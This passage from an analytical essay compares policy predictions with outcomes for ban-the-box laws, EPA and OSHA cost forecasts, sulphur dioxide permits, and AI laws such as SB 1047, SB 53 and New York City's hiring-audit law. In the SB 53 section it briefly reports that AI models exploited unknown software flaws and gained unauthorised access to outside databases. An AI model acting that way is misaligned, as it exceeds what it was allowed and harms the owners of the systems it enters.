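Some supporters accept that the laws may lead to harm but deny that the laws are at fault. NELP's *Racial Profiling in Hiring* objected in 2016 that the new studies blamed the reform for employers' discrimination. The law professor Noah Zatz made a similar point in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I*, and compared the argument against these laws to the one against minimum wages. Employers are responsible for their own discrimination, but legislators still need to know what employers will do, legally or not. Agan and Starr suggest combining the laws with better enforcement against racial discrimination or with tax credits for hiring people with records.

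The critics were right that the law would have an effect, since employers who had to remove the question treated Black and white applicants much more differently afterward. They were also right about the direction for callbacks, where the law widened the racial disparity it was meant to reduce. The direction for employment is unresolved, and a loss as large as 3.4 percentage points now looks doubtful. Stoll predicted "large" harm without giving a number, so the prediction gets no credit for size. The argument was also incomplete, because it left out the many employers who would hire people with records anyway and those who ignored the law. In Minneapolis–St Paul, 21 percent of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016.

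Supporters were right that people with records would get more callbacks, but so far the evidence that this leads to jobs comes only from government employment. Stoll's less famous prediction, that the bans would do little for people with records, has been more accurate than the prediction that they would harm everyone else.

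## Forecasts of what pollution and safety rules would cost

Researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes for groups of pollution and workplace safety rules, so they can study how often forecasts are wrong as well as why a particular one was. Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them, so the forecasts have a known date and are usually numerical. Agencies seldom check them afterward, because a check takes staff away from new rules and may embarrass the people who made the forecast.

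The simplest cost forecast multiplies the number of plants a rule will affect by the amount each plant will spend. As with the forecasts of minimum-wage job losses, an error in either number makes the total wrong.

### Twenty-five rules

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared agencies' cost forecasts for 25 rules with later estimates of what the rules cost. Most of the rules came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25 percent of it or inside the forecast's own margin of error. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules, accurate for five and too low for two, and there was too little information to judge the other six. The paper's abstract gives six underestimates, but the results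 for individual rules show only two.

A forecast of a rule's total cost can be too high because compliance costs less than expected or because fewer plants comply. Suppose the EPA expects 100 plants to cut 75 tons of pollution each, at $200,000 a plant. The forecast total is $20 million, or $2,667 a ton. If engineers find a way to do the job for $100,000 a plant, the total is $10 million and the plants still make the full cut. If half the plants ignore the rule, the total is also $10 million, but the cost per ton matches the forecast and the plants make only half the expected cut.

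Among the federal rules, mistakes about quantity mattered more. EPA and OSHA forecasts of the cost per unit were too high about as often as they were too low, with six rules each way. But OSHA overestimated how much its rules would reduce hazards in five of eight cases and never underestimated it. Five OSHA rules show how varied the reasons for a cheap outcome can be:

| Rule | Forecast cost | Later estimate | Main reason for the gap |
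|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in plastics plants (1974) | $1 billion | $228–278 million | A new process removed the chemical cheaply |
| Coke ovens, three steel firms (1976) | $91 million | $5–7 million | Firms did not fully comply |
| Cotton dust in textile mills (1978) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills modernised to meet foreign competition |
| Lead at work, equipment only (1978) | $150 million | $20 million | Employers used protective gear instead of cleaning the air |
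| Formaldehyde in foundries (1987) | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | OSHA overlooked an existing substitute |

OSHA underestimated what it would cost to comply properly with the coke oven rule, even though the rule looks like the biggest bargain. Firms may spend little on a rule because they avoid it, even when complying would be very expensive.

### Why forecasters miss cheap solutions

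Harrington and colleagues found many cases in which firms met a rule with technology that forecasters had not expected. When economists estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet make the substitute HFC-134a commercially. Five years later, most new American cars had it in their air conditioners. In another case, officials expected a limit on a toxic chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers found ways to adapt once the limit was official and had to destroy three cattle.

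Agencies have a legal reason to leave such responses out of their forecasts. Many US laws require them to base a standard on technology that is already available, so they estimate the cost of one such technology. Firms use that technology only if they find nothing cheaper, which makes the forecast closer to a ceiling than a best guess. Industry comments also push forecasts up, because firms complain loudly when an estimate is too low and nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high. Agencies also often soften a rule at the last minute without redoing the forecast.

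New technology also sometimes fails to appear. OSHA expected new smelting methods to reduce workers' exposure to lead, but more than fifteen years later those methods had not arrived. Some of the savings come from delay. If an industry fights a rule for years, its engineers have time to find cheaper methods, so the original forecast may have been about right for a rule imposed at once.

Harrington and colleagues found no sign that the EPA or OSHA understated what their rules would cost, which counts against the popular argument that agencies will do so because they gain from regulating. Agencies do understate the cost of things they buy, such as weapons and railways, perhaps because the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, whereas firms facing a new rule usually don't want it to take effect.

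### Bias or plain inaccuracy

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argued that the evidence does not justify having regulators lower their cost forecasts, even though earlier surveys had consistently found more overestimates than underestimates.

Suppose nine rules cost $50 million each and a tenth costs $550 million. The average is $100 million. An agency that forecasts $100 million for each rule will overestimate nine of the ten costs, but its total will be correct. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also make unbiased forecasts look too high. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is unbiased, but the ratio will be either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33.

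Simpson then found only 18 rules with usable figures for both forecast and actual total cost. Eight were Dutch, and only one came from the EPA. If forecasts were unbiased, a line fitted through the pairs should have a slope of one and an intercept of zero. The fitted slope was 0.95, which did not differ significantly from one, and the intercept did not differ significantly from zero. But the individual forecasts were poor, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson cautioned that failing to find bias in so few noisy figures is not strong evidence that there is none.

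The argument about rare disasters is sound, but it does not fit the 25 rules especially well. Both underestimates of total cost were for small rules, and overestimates were more common among the larger ones. A sample of 25 could easily miss a rare disaster, though, and a later rule, the federal Renewable Fuel Standard, may be one. It requires refiners to blend biofuels into petrol and diesel. In 2013 and 2014, the price of the credits refiners use to comply exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 percent. That price is an upper bound on the rule's effect on wholesale fuel prices. The EPA had expected a new kind of ethanol, made from grasses and farm waste, to become widely available, but it did not.

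### Benefits that fell short

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, compiled 34 comparisons of forecasts with actual results from nine new case studies. Agencies had overestimated costs in ten comparisons and underestimated them in two. In the others, which covered benefits or how well the rule worked, agencies had forecast too much in ten, too little in six and accurately in six. Morgenstern described this as a slight tendency to overestimate both.

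The ten cost overestimates are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from only three studies. Five concern energy standards for household appliances, four concern the same water-treatment loan programme in four states, and one concerns a rule protecting the habitat of endangered species. The appliance study also attributed any unforeseen technical progress to the standards, even though that progress would have made appliances cheaper and better without them.

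Forecasters overestimated benefits for more kinds of rules. A rule meant to keep salmonella out of eggs had no detectable effect on illness. A rule for pulp and paper mills cut chloroform by almost exactly the predicted amount, but cut another group of air pollutants by only half as much as predicted and had no significant effect on soot and dust. Rules on toxic air pollution from oil refineries, drug factories and furniture makers achieved little or nothing.

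The main objection to treating high cost forecasts as proof that regulation is a bargain is that the benefits may have been overestimated too. If an agency expects a rule to cost $200 million and bring $300 million in benefits, but it actually costs $100 million and brings $150 million, the cost forecast was twice the actual cost, but the net gain is only half what the agency expected.

### How firms complied

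Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. They could compare forecast and actual total costs for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two and was about right on the third, at least for its first years. Its estimates of cost per unit were probably too high for four rules and too low for two. Fraas and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the EPA's forecasts generally run high or low.

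They were more confident about how firms complied, which differed from what the EPA expected for ten of the 13 rules. Carmakers reformulated their paints instead of installing expensive equipment to clean up fumes. Some paper mills cut production of bleached paper, because bleaching caused the pollution. The EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years, which would have made the locomotives subject to a new emission standard. Railways rebuilt only 6 percent, possibly to put off the expense.

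Power companies responded according to how they were paid. Where state regulators set electricity prices and let companies recover the cost of new equipment from customers, companies bought more equipment than the EPA had projected, while companies that had to compete for customers bought less. Economists had predicted this kind of response decades earlier, but the EPA's forecasts didn't account for it.

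### The market in sulphur dioxide permits

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped their total emissions and created tradable permits, called allowances, each good for one ton. A station must hold an allowance for every ton it emits, and can sell spare allowances or save them for later years. The first phase began in 1995, and a stricter one covering more stations began in 2000.

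Suppose two stations each emit 10,000 tons and receive 5,000 allowances. The first can cut emissions for $100 a ton and the second for $400. If each cuts 5,000 tons, they spend a total of $2.5 million. If the first station instead cuts all 10,000 tons and sells its allowances to the second for $250 each, the same reduction costs $1 million. The first station makes a profit of $250,000, and the second pays $1.25 million instead of $2 million. In a well-functioning market, the price of an allowance settles near the cost of the most expensive ton that anyone cuts, so researchers can compare that price with cost forecasts.

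The incentive argument for permits is that once every ton cut is worth money, firms will look for cheaper ways to cut pollution, including ways no regulator has thought of.

Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulfur dioxide emissions went as high as $1,500 a ton, but allowances sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999. Because the $1,500 estimate came from industry, the difference doesn't prove that regulators exaggerate costs, as people have often claimed. The economist Dallas Burtraw thought it fair to compare a forecast of $250 with an actual price of about $125.

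Forecasts of the programme's total cost were more accurate. In 1990 the consultancy ICF predicted that the first phase would cost $450 million to $860 million a year, and that cutting the last ton would cost $199 to $226. Two later studies put the actual cost in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million, both within the forecast range. One of them put the cost of the last ton at $180, which was 10 to 20 percent less than forecast. Companies had also cut more than the law required and saved the spare allowances, so the country got a larger early reduction at roughly the expected cost.

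For the second phase, ICF had predicted that the last ton would cost $564 to $740. Estimates from the late 1990s were $276 to $498, but these were also forecasts, made before the phase began.

### Cheap coal and the search for savings

Several things made compliance cheaper than expected. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a power station's exhaust, captured about 95 percent of it instead of the expected 80 to 85 percent, and broke down less often than forecast. Engineers found that older boilers could burn a mixture with up to 40 percent low-sulphur coal, whereas forecasters had assumed 5 percent. Railway deregulation had also made it much cheaper to haul low-sulphur coal from the western states.

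The permit market did not make rail transport cheaper. Burtraw estimated that deregulation and other outside factors would have cut emissions by about two million tons without any new rule. That left stations with less to cut, which would have pulled the price of allowances below the forecast even if trading had not led anyone to look for savings. The permits more plausibly led to the better scrubbers and coal mixtures, since companies could sell the allowances that each improvement freed up. But cheaper rail transport also contributed to these improvements, because cheap western coal put pressure on the makers of scrubbers.

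None of the reviews divides the price gap between the two causes, and a clean division may be impossible. Cheap coal reduced the cost of compliance only because stations were free to use it. If Congress had required a scrubber at every station, stations would have had to pay for scrubbers even with cheap coal available. But a simple limit on each station's emissions would also have let them switch coal, so some of the saving came from leaving the method open rather than from trading.

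Fraas and colleagues report that companies also traded with each other less than expected, and relied more on moving allowances between their own stations and saving them. Railways kept some of the gains by charging more to deliver low-sulphur coal to stations with no other supplier. In 2002 almost a quarter of the generating units in one study were not using the cheapest method, apparently because of state politics. Morgenstern therefore lists the second phase as costing more than expected, whereas Harrington and colleagues list it as costing less. Both can be right, because Morgenstern compares the cost with a theoretical minimum, and Harrington and colleagues compare it with ICF's 1990 forecast.

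### Permits and static forecasts

Most of the agencies' forecasts were static, meaning they held technology and behaviour fixed and added up the cost of known equipment. The incentive argument for permits was more accurate because it allowed for people looking for savings. Eight of the 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues studied used permits or charges, and agencies overestimated the cost per unit for seven of them. In southern California, officials predicted in 1993 that permits for nitrogen oxides would cost $11,257 a ton in 1999, but in 1997 people were buying 1999 permits for about $1,800.

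Charges for driving into city centres also had larger effects than forecast. Singapore expected its 1975 scheme to cut traffic by 25 to 30 percent, and traffic fell by between a third and a half, though drivers took other routes and made congestion worse elsewhere. Bergen, in Norway, expected a 3 percent fall and got 6 to 7 percent.

The eight rules come from only six programmes, and a market does not guarantee low costs. The Renewable Fuel Standard also used tradable credits, but they could not make up for the shortage of a fuel that nobody was producing in large quantities.

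### Which rules get a second look

Researchers study rules they can get data on, and power stations report far more data than most businesses. Eleven of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed are about the sulphur dioxide programme. Economists also like permit markets, as Harrington and colleagues admit, and may be keener to re-examine them. Surveys also reuse one another's cases. A 2005 review by the White House budget office found a more even split, with 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 accurate forecasts, but it took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

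If high cost forecasts stopped some rules from taking effect, the forecasts for the remaining rules should lean towards underestimates, which makes the number of overestimates a little more surprising.

Nearly all these comparisons also count only direct spending on compliance, leaving out managers' time, discouraged investment and effects on other industries. In some models of the whole economy, the long-run cost of environmental rules is 30 to 50 percent higher than direct spending, but researchers have not been able to test those models against outcomes.

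### Scoring the forecasts

The incentive argument for sulphur dioxide permits was right that companies would look for cheaper ways to cut emissions. It was also right about the direction of costs, since allowances cost less than forecasters expected, but it included no figure, so it can't be judged on size. ICF's forecast of the first phase's total cost was fairly accurate, but the industry's forecast of $1,500 a ton was far too high.

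The argument left out state regulators, railways with captive customers, and where the remaining pollution would go. In 2002, trading shifted emissions from power stations west of the Mississippi to more densely populated parts of the East. By one estimate, health damage that year was several billion dollars greater than if each station had kept to its own allowances.

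## AI rules already passed

Researchers had decades to compare forecasts about cars and pollution with what happened, but New York City's law on hiring algorithms, one of the oldest AI rules, has applied only since July 2023. California's governor vetoed the most disputed bill, and Colorado's legislature postponed and then rewrote a law before it took effect. People made confident predictions about all of these measures, but it is too early to judge most of those predictions.

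### The California bill that never took effect

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and the attorney general could have sued them.

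That month Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that it would hurt small developers, universities and open models, which anyone can download and modify. Few startups could afford to train a covered model, so the argument was that the bill would hurt them indirectly. A developer cannot control what strangers do with a model they have downloaded. If it may be held responsible for the harm they cause, it is safer not to release the model, and startups then cannot build on it.

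Wiener answered the prediction that developers would leave California by saying that the bill applied to any company doing business there, wherever it was based. A developer that moved its engineers to Texas would have had the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. The bill therefore created little incentive to leave, although founders might still have left out of irritation or fear of the next bill.

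Supporters argued that liability would make developers more careful. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and $4 million of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing prevents $5 million of expected harm, but a developer that pays nothing for accidents saves money by skipping it. If the developer has to pay for the whole accident, the testing saves it $5 million on average, which is more than the testing costs. But a developer with only $2 billion can lose no more than that, so the testing saves it just $1 million on average and it skips the testing anyway. The argument works best for accidents a company can afford to pay for, and the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent could be larger.

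Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so neither side's predictions were tested. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that the state needed safety rules but rejected any "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed a replacement, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had dropped safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The duties in the right-hand column below come from the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

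| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Outside audits | Required | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

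SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its largest fine is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. Under SB 1047, the largest fine for the cheapest covered model would have been about $10 million. SB 53 also does not hold developers responsible for what other people do with an open model, which was the basis of the argument about startups. Even if every developer stays in California and keeps releasing open models under SB 53, the critics of SB 1047 could still have been right about that bill.

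### What developers have published

SB 53 rests on the incentive argument that developers will take more care if they must state publicly how they manage dangerous models, because outsiders can then hold them to what they said. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes a second purpose of the law, to give legislators evidence for later rules.

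Developers have published what the law requires, but many were already doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment from the month before the law took effect, quotes OpenAI's promise to release the scope of its tests and its reasons for each major deployment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers whose model documentation already contains the required information can comply without writing anything new. The law's clearest effect is that these developers must now keep publishing this information.

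*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through every public version Zhu could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks. It counts a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, when, or how firmly. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify, or identified only vaguely, 64 percent of the material changes. The figure was 70 percent for changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent for those that strengthened one.

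California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can comply by explaining why it rewrote the document without listing the promises it dropped, and Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic, one of the twelve developers, now keeps a separate compliance framework with an itemised list of changes, and its promise to publish changes within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word. This is the best sign that the law has changed a developer's conduct. But Anthropic withdrew the three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so readers cannot check the list against them.

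SB 53 might even encourage weaker promises, since a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Zhu's count is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because much of the period he studied came before the law and he did not compare revisions before and after. The count also weights trivial and serious changes equally. A language model made by Anthropic did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the documents independently, though repeated runs of the model gave mostly consistent results.

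It is also too early to say whether developers are taking more care. The state's emergency services office has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing anonymised summaries of the incidents developers report. According to the Carnegie report, since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents do not show that the law failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

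### Whether developers left California

Governor Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* gave the same figure when he signed SB 53. Both counts came before the law took effect, so they are a baseline for measuring how many companies leave the state. Nobody seems to have published a later count, or an estimate of how many models developers withheld because of SB 53.

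There are reasons to doubt that the effect was large. The law requires little that the biggest developers did not already do, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. The Carnegie report describes striking progress in mathematics and coding in the following year, which a severe chilling effect would have prevented but a small one might not have. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

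### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that screen applicants or employees with certain automated tools to have the tools independently audited for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tools. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal guidance generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum.

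Supporters of New York City's law on automated hiring tools expected published audits to push employers towards fairer tools, because applicants could avoid the worst employers and regulators could investigate them. This only works if employers post their audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, four months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses, where automated screening could be more common.

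The number of published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 grew slowly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, with reports from about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software. That software often includes automated screening, but nobody knows how much of it the law covers.

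### How discretion kept audits off the web

Under city rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers buy the same scoring software, one may need an audit while the other does not. An employer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decision, and the interview and references 30 percent each, needs an audit. An employer that gives the interview 40 percent, and the score and references 30 percent each, does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot see the weights.

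Wright and colleagues do not count a missing audit as a violation, because the employer may not use the kind of tool the law covers, may consider its tool exempt, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

An employer with a bad result also has reason to withhold it. Suppose, hypothetically, that posting a ratio of 0.7 adds a 5 percent chance of a discrimination case costing $5 million, an expected loss of $250,000. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the chance of that fine is 1 percent, hiding the audit has an expected cost of about $5,500. Enforcement relied on complaints, and *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that, according to a city spokesperson,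 there had been none.

The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. At least one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

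Even a posted audit can mislead if it leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found that this information was missing for many applicants, and that tools that appear to pass could fail if those applicants were counted. Suppose a tool advances 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. It also advances 20 of 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the tool would have advanced 245 of 700 women, or 35 percent, and the ratio would be 0.7.

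So few audits are public that nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### The claim that firms drop useful algorithms

Critics of such laws predict that if a rule makes a source of information risky to use, employers will fall back on something worse. This is similar to the prediction about banning questions on criminal records. The economist Roland Fryer wrote in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026) that companies he works with, fearing legal exposure, had abandoned hiring algorithms that were better than people at choosing on merit. He concluded that rules against discrimination were increasing it.

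The mechanism is plausible. Suppose an employer's interviewers advance 30 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67, and an algorithm would raise the Black rate to 23 percent, a ratio of 0.77. The algorithm is fairer, but using it creates a record of a failing score that a plaintiff can use. New York's law requires no audit of the interviewers, so an employer worried about lawsuits might well choose the interviewers.

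Fryer's article criticises an Illinois law, and aritang's online summary, *WSJ Opinion*, attributes the abandoned algorithms to that law. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update* explains that it bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions. Fryer wrote only eleven weeks after the law took effect, and the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) shows that the state was still proposing its rules on these notices in May.

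Fryer named no company, gave no number and did not say where the firms were. The firms may have been reacting to federal discrimination law or other states' laws, or had commercial reasons they preferred not to give. No published data seem to show how many Illinois employers have dropped hiring tools since the law took effect.

The nearest evidence comes from New York, where one of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of Local Law 144. Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service that some employers had stopped using AI tools, and that some of his clients feared this would make their applicant pools less diverse. Some firms have responded as Fryer describes, but the 26 replies are a poor basis for estimating how many, since employers chose whether to reply.

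For Fryer's conclusion to hold, the abandoned tools would also have to be less discriminatory than whatever replaced them, and the harm from losing them would have to exceed any benefit from employers fixing or dropping biased ones. A good test would be a difference-in-differences comparison of hiring by race in Illinois and similar states, separating occupations where employers had relied on such tools from those where they had not. Ban-the-box research is a reason to wait for that test, because its clear result for callbacks did not clearly extend to employment.

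### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide revenue, compared with 4 percent under the GDPR.

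The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, predicted in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter warning that companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw. The European Commission argued that rules would make people trust AI and therefore use it more. Supporters of the GDPR had made a similar prediction about online services.

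The think tank's 2021 forecast depended mainly on the high-risk rules, which the Act scheduled for August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. A study of investment in 2025 would therefore measure what investors expected of these rules, not the cost of complying with them. Expectations can affect investment, as the funding of young European firms before and after the GDPR suggests. But the forecast's two sums were estimates of compliance costs, so an early fall in investment would not confirm them.

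People also cite delayed product launches as evidence against the AI Act. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024 and released them the following year, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish privacy regulator objected. These delays support the general argument that European rules slow launches, but they do not show what effect the AI Act has had. Nobody seems to have published a credible estimate of the Act's effect on investment or launches.

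### Obstacles to a better test

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53's stricter rules. With so few companies, one company's change of strategy can look like an effect of the law. Small numbers also limited Zhu's test of whether developers that itemise their changes disclose more than those that write a narrative. He compared eight pairs of documents and found a difference of eight percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance.

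As with the GDPR, there is no unregulated comparison group, because the same companies sell the same models nearly everywhere. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for a safety framework and came into use only months before SB 53, so a developer that publishes a framework may be responding to the code, the California law or both.

Fast growth in AI spending hides even fairly large effects of a law. If a company would have increased its spending by 60 percent in a year and a law leaves that spending 5 percent lower than it would have been, spending still rises 52 percent. To detect the loss, researchers would need to know, to within a few percentage points, how much spending would have grown without the law. Peltzman faced the same difficulty with road deaths.

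Legislators also keep changing the rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and then delayed it from February to June 2026, and Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* says the original version will never be enforced. Barnes & Thornburg's *Several State AI Laws Set to Go Into Effect in 2026* reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered a review of state AI laws that conflict with federal plans, giving companies a reason to delay complying. California has added laws on independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, so researchers will find it hard to isolate the effects of SB 53.

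### Scoring the predictions

The arguments about SB 1047 and the EU's high-risk rules can't be scored yet, because nobody has measured the outcome of either under a rule in force. The other arguments can be scored only in part.

| Argument | Existence | Direction | Size | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public audits will make hiring tools fairer (New York City) | Weak hit: a few employers posted audits | Unresolved | No figure given | Miss: it left out employers' freedom to exempt themselves and their fear of lawsuits |
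| Legal risk makes firms drop good hiring tools (Fryer) | Probable hit in New York, unresolved in Illinois | Unresolved | No figure given | Unresolved |
| Publishing safety frameworks makes developers take more care (SB 53) | Weak hit: at least one developer changed how it reports revisions | Unresolved | No figure given | Probable miss: developers can weaken promises without listing the changes |

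## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table scores each prediction on existence, direction, size and completeness. A case has two rows if supporters and opponents of the rule both made predictions. "No figure" means nobody put a number on the effect beforehand. The last row covers airlines, whose fares the US government began to deregulate in the late 1970s.

| Prediction | Existence | Direction | Size | Completeness |
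|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wages destroy jobs | Hit | Narrow hit in Germany, unresolved in the US | Miss in Germany | Miss |
| Minimum wages raise both pay and employment | Hit | Split: employment mostly did not rise, but few jobs were lost | No figure | Miss |
| Concealed guns deter criminals | Unresolved | Probable miss | Miss | Miss |
| Concealed guns bring more crime | Hit | Probable hit | Unresolved | Unresolved |
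| Riskier driving cancels the benefit of safer cars | Hit in racing, unresolved for belts | Miss | Miss for belts, unresolved for airbags | Unresolved |
| Seat belt laws save lives | Hit | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| The GDPR hurts small firms and investment | Hit | Probable hit | No figure | Miss |
| The GDPR gives people control and builds trust | Hit | Split: firms hold less data, but trust did not rise | No figure | Miss |
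| Rent caps shrink the rental stock | Hit | Hit for existing homes, unresolved for construction | No figure | Miss |
| Rent caps keep a city affordable | Hit | Split: sitting tenants gained, newcomers probably lost | No figure | Miss |
| Ban-the-box laws hurt young Black men | Hit | Split: hit for callbacks, unresolved for jobs | No figure | Miss |
| Ban-the-box laws help people with records | Hit | Split: hit for callbacks, but for jobs only in government | No figure | Miss |
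| Tradable permits make pollution cuts cheaper | Hit | Hit | No figure | Miss |
| Public audits make hiring tools fairer | Weak hit | Unresolved | No figure | Miss |
| Legal risk makes firms drop good hiring tools | Probable hit in New York | Unresolved | No figure | Unresolved |
| Publishing safety frameworks makes AI developers careful | Weak hit | Unresolved | No figure | Probable miss |
| Freeing airlines lowers fares | Hit | Hit | Unresolved | Miss |

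The arguments score a plain hit on existence in twelve of the seventeen rows and a clear miss in none. They score no hits on size or completeness. Both results are partly due to the scoring. An argument gets a hit on existence if even some people respond as it describes, but a miss on completeness if it left out anything that mattered, and a check ten years later is likely to find something.

People usually argue about the direction of a rule's effect, and predictions of direction have a mixed record. Six were right or probably right, two were wrong or probably wrong, and six were only partly right. It is too early to judge the other three, which are all about AI. Opponents and supporters of rules each made three of the right or probably right predictions. Opponents made both of the wrong or probably wrong ones, but supporters made more of the partly right ones, and with so few predictions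 the difference means little.

The four predictions that got the size of an effect wrong all overstated it: German job losses, the fall in murders, the damage done by riskier driving and the lives saved by seat belts. ICF's forecast of what the first phase of the sulphur dioxide programme would cost came closest to being right. It has no row of its own because it was a consultancy's costing of one specific programme.

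### Why some predictions got the direction right

People's responses are easiest to predict when they involve a single, easy step. A website can drop a vendor by deleting some code, and many San Francisco owners could make more by selling a flat than by renting it out. Both groups did roughly what critics had predicted. The cases where it is doubtful that the predicted effect exists mostly involve a longer chain of steps. Concealed guns deter a robber only if the robber hears that permits are easier to get, thinks a particular victim may be armed, and fears that enough to walk away. If each step has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, all three happen about 34 percent of the time.

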